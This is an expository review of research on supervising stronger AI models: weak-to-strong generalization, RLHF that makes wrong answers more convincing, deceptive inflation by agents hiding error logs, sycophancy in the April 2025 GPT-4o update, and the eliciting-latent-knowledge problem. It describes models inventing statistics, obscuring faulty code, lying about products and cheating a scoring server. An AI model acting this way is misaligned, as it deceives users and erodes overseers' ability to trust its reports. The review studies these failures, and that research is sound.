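A student model that could fit any pattern and had unlimited data would reproduce its teacher's mistakes exactly. It can do better only if something keeps it from fitting those mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), most theories assume the student has an advantage the teacher lacks: a greater capacity to represent the task, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stops early. The paper examines whether any such advantage is necessary.

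According to Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student model corrects its teacher's mistakes when it cannot copy them without also getting other labels wrong. Their example is a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative in the opposite case. A student that only counts words can learn this rule perfectly without improving on the teacher. But a student that represents the meaning of the text treats paraphrases alike. To copy the teacher's mistake on a scathing review that contains "incredible", it would also have to mislabel similar reviews that the teacher labelled correctly.

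The theory turns this into a limit on the student's error. For a student whose answer never changes when a review is paraphrased, and under some further conditions,

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and $c$ measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly labelled reviews to the mislabelled ones. A high $c$ means most mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled neighbours.

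Lang and colleagues estimated these quantities on film reviews. For negative reviews, the teacher was wrong on 11%, $d$ was 0.12 and $c$ was 0.85. These values limit the student's error to about 9%, and the student was wrong on 4% in the worst of five runs. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong on 33% and $c$ was only 0.50. The limit was 37%, so the theory did not guarantee that the student would improve on the teacher, and the student was wrong on 35%.

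This suggests a problem with human misconceptions. Someone who is mistaken about vitamin D and bone fractures will probably give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Few paraphrases of the question would then be labelled correctly, so a student model could copy the mistake without contradicting many other labels.

Other results relate the student's gain over the teacher to its misfit, meaning how far the student remains from the teacher's labels after training. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under ideal conditions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. If the teacher's average squared error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification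 tasks.

One of the ideal conditions is that the student can represent the correct answers exactly. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when it can't. Two sets of supervisors are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student does better when it cannot represent the supervisors' largest errors, because training then filters them out. When it can represent them, it learns them, and its own limitations add further error.

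Developers cannot distinguish these situations from the labels. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same questions, the same labels and the same trained student. In one, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by 3, and in the other it is higher by 1. Developers cannot tell which case they are in from any amount of unlabelled data, so they need some correct labels. Choosing among supervisors may take only a modest number of these, which depends on how many supervisors there are and not on how complex the student is. The proofs cover a simple class of learners and not the full training of a language model, but more complicated models will probably also require some correct labels.

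*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak teacher's confidence should match its accuracy and that the student should not train for too long. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines misleading patterns in the training data, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. These patterns add a separate source of error, and the student picks up less of what the teacher has learned about them when the two models represent the patterns differently.

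### Better methods in 2026

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

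Several of the agents' methods estimated which weak labels to trust. One method, which had a PGR of 0.78, asked the strong model each question in several wordings before any training. It compared those answers with the weak label and the weak model's confidence, estimated how likely the label was to be wrong, and trained the student on the revised probabilities.

A PGR of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if it held up elsewhere, but so far it has held up only partly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking programs. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs, because it relied on the strong model's initial answers, which were poor on that task. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system,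 the improvement was within the margin of error.

The agents also had help that nobody would have on questions beyond human ability. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. The student never trained on those answers, but the scores guided every choice of method. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such cheating. Cheating aside, the experiment shows that good methods exist for these tasks and that agents can find them when they can score their attempts against gold labels.

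*Trust Functions* (2026) also tries to learn when to trust a weak model's labels, using that model's internal representations. Developers can't read anything equivalent from a human evaluator, so the method would need a substitute, such as the evaluator's stated confidence or the time taken to answer.

### Are human errors easier to copy?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a small model is a poor stand-in for a person. A strong language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is probably very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. It has had much less training in predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. If human mistakes are easier to copy, a strong model trained on human labels could become a human simulator, which gives the answer its evaluators would give even when that answer is wrong. The PGR from experiments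 with two models would then be too optimistic.

Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves and agree that their design only partly captures the problem. They ran three tests to see how much it matters.

In the first, on science questions, they designed the student so that it could reproduce its supervisor's reasoning exactly. Both were simple classifiers, but the supervisor used only some of a language model's internal features, while the student used all of them. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the supervisor's own, the student corrected the random errors but repeated the supervisor's.

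The second test compared several patterns of error, each with the same number of wrong labels, and the students' results varied widely. Students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels fell on the longest questions than when they came from a weak model. Human evaluators could plausibly err in the same pattern, since a hurried evaluator is more likely to misjudge a long text than a short one.

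In the third test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the weak model's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05, although the method still helped on several tasks.

These results support the objection more than they answer it. They don't show how bad the problem would be with human labels, because no real evaluator's mistakes are as easy to predict as a verdict printed in the question. Human errors are presumably harder to predict than that but easier to predict than a small model's errors, and the difference from the printed verdict may shrink as models get better at predicting people. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which eight- and nine-year-old children would label a strong model's training data. The mistakes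 in the labels would then be human ones, and adults could check the model's answers.

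## Does training on human approval produce answers that only look right?

A model trained on a fixed set of flawed labels learns mistakes that people have already made. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so it can also find new mistakes that people would approve.

Suppose that on some hard question a model gives a correct answer 40% of the time, a clumsy wrong answer 50% of the time and a persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time. Hurried evaluators approve 60% of the correct answers, 30% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the persuasive ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealised formula for what training does to such a mix:

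$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the reward is simply the approval rate, the formula gives these results:

| Training | Correct | Clumsy and wrong | Persuasive and wrong | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 10% | 47% |
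| Moderate ($\beta = 5$) | 51% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| Strong ($\beta = 20$) | 7% | under 1% | 93% | 79% |

Moderate training helps, because it mostly removes clumsy mistakes. Strong training makes the answers much worse, but approval keeps rising, so a developer who saw only the last column would keep training. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. A trait becomes more common exactly when the original answers that have it have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than those that don't. As $\beta$ grows, that average depends more and more on the highest-rated answers, so a rare but very convincing kind of mistake can come to dominate.

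The remaining mistakes also become harder to catch. In the example, evaluators approve 38% of wrong answers before training and 65% after moderate training, even though the model has improved. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

The difference between correct and convincing answers is easiest to analyse when evaluators can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs drivers and then a program that needs them. The evaluator reads only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

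Suppose an agent earns 1 point for installing only the drivers and 11 if it also completes a second installation, which works half the time. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hides the error, because people dislike hidden errors. When the log doesn't mention the second installation, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers (1 point) or hid a failure (−5), and so values the log at the average, −2.

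| What the agent does | Actual average value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts both and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts both and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this evaluator's ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. A hidden failure looks like −2 to the evaluator, while an honest one looks like −4, and this difference outweighs the effect of the evaluator's suspicion. Honest logging earns higher ratings only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six.

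Lang, Foote and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. To define it, they write $G$ for what a course of events is really worth and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for what the evaluator thinks it is worth, and measure two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is overestimation and $E^-$ is underestimation. An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best possible agent, it causes more overestimation on average and looks better to the evaluator. In the table, hiding errors causes an average overestimation of 1.5 points and honest logging causes none.

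Making evaluators more suspicious does not solve the problem, because it can also lead training to favour worse work. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with no record of it means a failure was hidden. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator values this at −4.4. Attempting the second installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail over stopping. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation but does worse work than the best agent would.

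The paper's main theorem applies when what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened. If training on the ratings settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, and the best behaviour does not look best to the evaluator, then the trained behaviour must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification.

An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average. But training changes the agent's behaviour, so a level of suspicion that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. Developers could also correct for what evaluators can't see by including a model of the evaluator's beliefs in the training process. Lang, Foote and colleagues did this with an accurate model in four small simulations, and the agent found the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth it still hid errors, because a successful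 installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the ratings can't show how much the evaluator would mind its use.

The theorem assumes unlimited feedback from an evaluator who weighs the possibilities consistently, but real people don't weigh them consistently. It shows that the incentive exists, but we need an experiment to find out whether the incentive affects real training.

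### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment, using the programming task and multiple-choice questions about long passages, with each question cut down to two possible answers. A model picked one answer and wrote an argument for it. The evaluators for these questions were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

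The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. One was a general model trained on users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The reward for programming was the two-test rule described earlier.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
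|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passages, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that takes the experiment as evidence of a "performance illusion", reports that correctness fell 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the specialised reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

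The last column, the false positive rate, is the most important. As the invented example showed, this rate can rise because a model has stopped making obvious mistakes. Wen and colleagues guarded against that by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate still rose, so the model's wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the model's output after training than on its output before training. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the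 problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics, which the evaluator then cited as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

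Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe. In earlier research, a similar probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write it whenever a trigger appeared. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance, even after tuning. A method that detects deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss those that arise unintentionally in training. One possible reason is that a model trained with a trigger processes triggered requests differently, while a model that has gradually learned to make convincing mistakes may have no internal sign that they are wrong.

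### Faults in the experiment

The paper's importance depends on its claim that the effect arose from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the work but came to doubt this claim after rerunning the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

Chandna and colleagues found two serious faults in the passage task. First, neither reward model was given the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it had almost no way to tell whether the answer was right. Second, the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model that had to answer. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% lacked enough information to settle the question. In their reruns, the trained model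 gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by making its answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, but only with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original set-up.

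Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the new model and prompting but the old faults. Accuracy stayed near 50%, so the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. But reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while correctness falls, did not recur. This run therefore doesn't support the claim in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. It suggests that the original result was fragile and depended partly on the older model or its prompting. Their definition is also strict. It excludes cases where the reward rises while correctness stays flat, which is close to what the original paper reported.

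The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since a person short of time can't check a long passage either. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do so. In their view, whether such an effect counts as unintended is a matter of degree.

The point about time is partly reasonable, but the evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model was not given the passage. The paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not discuss either limitation. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the answering model's, so readers could not have learned from the table that the reward model lacked the passage.

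Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more of the trained model's wrong answers still holds for that model. They expect the effect would disappear in a corrected version of the experiment, because a model presumably has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people in the same way, but nobody has checked. The passage task no longer supports an inference about ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally make sure the model could see the text it was answering questions about.

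The programming result is more reliable. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. Still, the evidence comes from ten students, the rise in their error rate only just reached statistical significance, and the reward came from the two-test rule rather than a model trained on ratings.

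The corrected run is also encouraging, because training on general human preferences made the model much more accurate when it could find the correct answer and the reward model could check it. Neither version of the passage task tested a different problem in supervising advanced models, where the model has the relevant facts and its evaluators do not.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

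The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' purchases fell, until customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, although its own table showed that they did not. The researchers trained a second version on ratings given after a simulation showed what the customer had bought and whether it met the requirement. A false claim then didn't improve the rating, because it couldn't change whether the product met the requirement.

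Liang and colleagues tested both versions of the chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each participant talked to one version, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
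|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (1 is best, −1 is a useless purchase) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. This is good evidence that training on immediate approval can produce advice that only looks right, even when the model has access to the correct information.

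The study differs considerably from real RLHF. The participants were real, but the training feedback came from a larger language model that played the customer. The chatbots were small, and customers had no way to check the shop's claims before buying. The human study compared two trained chatbots with each other, not with an untrained one, so the evidence that things got worse during training comes from the simulation. Showing people the outcome worked because whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear-cut fact, but evaluators of a research proposal may have to wait years for an outcome that clear.

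Immediate approval may also be an unreliable training target. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the times the researcher secretly swapped the text they had preferred for the one they had rejected.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a real product concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model praised people excessively, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

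The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its later, more detailed diagnosis an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-based reward from that of the other changes.

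OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. The automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured it. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The user trial relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem, so it could not show that the approval was misplaced.

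However, people noticed the flattery within days, which makes this a milder failure than a convincing wrong program. Flattery becomes obvious to anyone who reads enough of it. A similar drift towards subtle errors in long calculations could last much longer, because reading more answers doesn't make those errors obvious.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

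The researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On questions where the reward model gave higher scores for agreeing with the user's mistake, the chosen reply agreed more often as the number of candidates grew. On the rest, more candidates led to more corrections. Selecting for high reward can therefore make a model's replies more or less truthful, depending on which kind of reply the reward model scores higher on a given question.

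Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, developers need to know which beliefs are false, and on the hardest questions they often don't. The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it. This is untested, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the users who wrote the messages.

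## Why do correct answers on easy questions not settle the hard ones?

Developers could train a model only on questions that people answer correctly, so that it has no human mistakes to copy, and hope that it also answers harder questions correctly. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. But a model can get easy questions right in more than one way, and some of those ways give wrong answers to hard questions.

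### The diamond and the camera

The best-known example is the case of the tampered security cameras, which Christiano and two co-authors set out in full in their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. A diamond sits in a vault with so many locks, motors and sensors that no person could operate it well. An AI system runs the vault instead:

1. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of commands, and predicts what the camera will show next.
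2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches for commands whose predicted video would win approval, and carries them out.

Some commands keep a thief out, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. People approve both because the videos look the same. But the predictor could hardly forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft unless it represented the tampering.

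Developers could therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" To train it, they let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices, so every label is correct.

Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the commands, and gives that answer.

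| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief fails | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: clumsy tampering | No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Later: undetectable tampering | No | "No" | "Yes" | None |

Training changes a reporter only when its answers differ from the labels. The human simulator and the direct translator both match every label, so they have the same training loss and the data favours neither. Developers left undetectable tampering out of the training data because people could not have labelled it correctly. If they had included it, the fooled evaluators would have written "yes", and training would have favoured the human simulator. Leaving these cases out prevents that, but it does not make training favour the direct translator.

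A human simulator also gives no protection against commands chosen because they look good. If a plan would fool a person who watched the video, a reporter that simulates that person will also give a reassuring answer. More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might find ways to fool people watching those too.

### The two reporters as formulas

Christiano has also written the two ways of answering as formulas, which show exactly where they differ. Let $s$ be a history, meaning one complete course of events, such as a thief breaking in and running away. $P$ gives the probability that a person assigns to each history in advance, and $O(s)$ is what the person would observe if $s$ happened. When the person observes $\omega$ and hears the question $q$, the answer is

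$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

The expression $P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)$ stands for the person's probabilities after they rule out every history that does not fit the observation. The function Answer turns a question and a set of probabilities into a reply in ordinary language.

The model has its own histories $s'$, probabilities $P'$ and predicted observations $O'(s')$, which may use quite different concepts. A translation $c$ turns each of the model's histories into one that the person could describe:

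$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big)$$

The human simulator computes HumanAnswer, and the direct translator computes IntendedAnswer. Suppose $\omega$ is a video of the diamond on its pedestal, together with the commands sent to the vault. The person thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the video is fake. The model detects that the commands tamper with the camera, and puts the chance at 95%. HumanAnswer is then "yes, the diamond is there" and IntendedAnswer is "no".

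Both formulas use the same observation and the same meanings of words, but they differ in whose understanding of the world they use to interpret the evidence. HumanAnswer assumes that the person reasons flawlessly from what they believe, so a more careful evaluator with unlimited time would still be fooled.

### Matching the model's concepts to ours

The translation $c$ is easy to describe when we know how the person and the predictor each represent the world. The person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. The translation then finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of those three places they are in.

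Nobody knows in advance what concepts a real neural network uses. It might represent the world as atoms, as abstractions that people lack, or as a mixture that only partly matches anything people would recognise. Christiano and his co-authors use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the right correspondence between the model's concepts and people's. An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world.

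A penalty on complexity could lead training to favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator, over the direct translator. A model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the translation $c$ can become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, so beyond some point simulating a person would be simpler than translating. Language models are already good at predicting people and may need little extra machinery to simulate them. The direct translator could still be simpler, because the predictor already represents what happened, whereas a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano has said he is not very confident that translation is the more complex of the two, and the answer may differ from one network to another.

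Some of the model's knowledge may have no translation into human concepts. If the model tracked bacteria and the person had no such concept, $c$ could describe an infection only as an illness without an apparent cause. An honest reporter would then leave out the bacteria, even though they explain what happens next.

### Two remedies and how they fail

Under the 2021 report's test, one researcher proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single such case is enough to reject the method.

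One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who watch the video by tampering with it, and then label what really happened. Suppose people know of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. A colleague who only thinks to check three others will believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the colleague then gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

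Training could instead produce a better simulator, which checks for all hundred flaws and makes the best possible use of what people know. It detects the ninth flaw and matches the operator's label. It is wrong only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so the two reporters again perform equally well. Their answers differ later, when the system tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more facts, but this would only raise the level of understanding that a simulator has to imitate.

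Another idea is to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only a little. It came from a contest that the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022, which attracted 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes a thief who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen goes up in one second on the first attempt, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and a direct translator reports a theft in both. A human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine attempts but says that the diamond is safe in the tenth.

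To apply the penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's activations have changed. But the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply in response to a tiny change in activations, so the penalty would fall on the honest reporter rather than on the simulator.

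These counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, not that they usually would. A reporter that imitates ordinary observers seems a likely kind of failure, and labels from a person who staged the tampering would still expose it. At the time of the report, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. Their main example is a model that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers can check its answers about those. Nobody has measured the sunshine. The theorem depends on three definitions:

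- **Latent variable:** something that a person or model does not observe directly when making a decision. Sunshine is latent for the developers, so the reward cannot depend directly on it. It is latent for the model too, but the model may be better at inferring it from the measurements.
- **Honest:** an honest model gives the answer that it considers most probable, given what it observes. Such an answer can still be false, as when a football referee relies on a linesman who has made a mistake.
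- **Robustly capable:** a robustly capable model earns the highest expected reward under every change of conditions. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the reward depends on the actual wind, it stops trusting the gauge.

Being robustly capable in training means the same thing, but only for the conditions that occur in training. Suppose an evaluator rewards the model for matching the evaluator's own best guess, and this guess is always right in training but wrong under some other conditions. Suppose also that the training method is indifferent between models that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. According to the theorem, the method may then produce a model that gives the evaluator's guess instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

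The proof compares two goals. Let $D$ be the model's answer, $E$ the evaluator's guess, and $y^*$ the most probable value of the latent variable, given what the model observes:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = y^* \qquad\qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

Each goal is worth 0 otherwise. In training, $E$ always equals $y^*$, so the goals reward the same answers. A model that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under all conditions would therefore also pursue $U$ perfectly in training, and an indifferent method might produce it. When conditions change and $E$ differs from $y^*$, this model gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

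Suppose the weather model's evaluator assumes that every dry day is sunny. If all the training reports come from a summer in which that was true, the evaluator makes no mistakes, so an honest model and an evaluation simulator both get perfect scores. In winter, both models receive a report of a cold, dry, windless day and infer that there was fog. The honest model answers that the sun was not shining, while the evaluation simulator answers that it was.

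A companion theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training, meaning the model can predict when the evaluator's guess will differ from the most probable truth. Under some technical conditions, every robustly capable model is then dishonest, because honest answers receive less reward. Real training doesn't reach the highest possible reward, which is one reason the students in weak-to-strong experiments copied only some of their supervisors' errors.

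According to the paper's main theorem, developers cannot be certain of getting an honest model if they judge it only by its behaviour and have no reason to think that their training method favours honest models over equally successful simulators. The abstract describes this more broadly, as a limit on every method whose feedback depends only on behaviour. But the proof also needs the assumption of indifference between honest models and simulators, and the result depends mostly on that assumption.

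Real training methods probably favor some models over others, even when the models behave identically on the training data. One model can be much easier for training to find, and that model could be honest, but the theorem gives no probability that it is. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that reward or select a model according to its internal activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for research.

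The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, developers would again face the problem of matching the model's concepts to their own, and it may be unclear what an honest answer is when a question refers to something the model doesn't represent.

### When easy training does carry over

Whether real training tends towards correct answers on harder questions is partly a matter for experiment, and some of the results are encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and compared them with models trained on hard ones. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

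$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

SGR is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy questions, divided by the gain from training on hard ones. If a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, its SGR is 80%, because training on easy questions produced 8 of the 10 percentage points.

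The questions ranged from primary school science to university physics and computer science. Across six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. In some tests, the "training" was only ten worked examples in the prompt. On university questions, a model recovered 74% of the gap with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with third-grade examples.

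A model cannot learn university physics from ten questions written for eight-year-olds. Hase and colleagues suggest that such easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by encouraging it to give true answers in general. They also found that easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong could be better training data than hard questions with 20% wrong. This supports training on questions that people can label correctly, even when those questions are easier than the ones that matter.

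Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model to check solutions to easier competition math problems, then used it to score solutions to harder ones. They reasoned that the ability to check solutions may carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. A vote weighted by the reward model's scores reached 52.5% accuracy with 1,024 solutions per problem, while a plain vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46%. The weighted vote's advantage was larger on the harder problems.

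Reinforcement learning with the reward model helped less on hard problems. A smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0% overall, slightly above the previous best result for training on all difficulty levels. But its accuracy on hard problems rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems solved. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems of every difficulty level, so correct answers to hard problems had some influence on the result.

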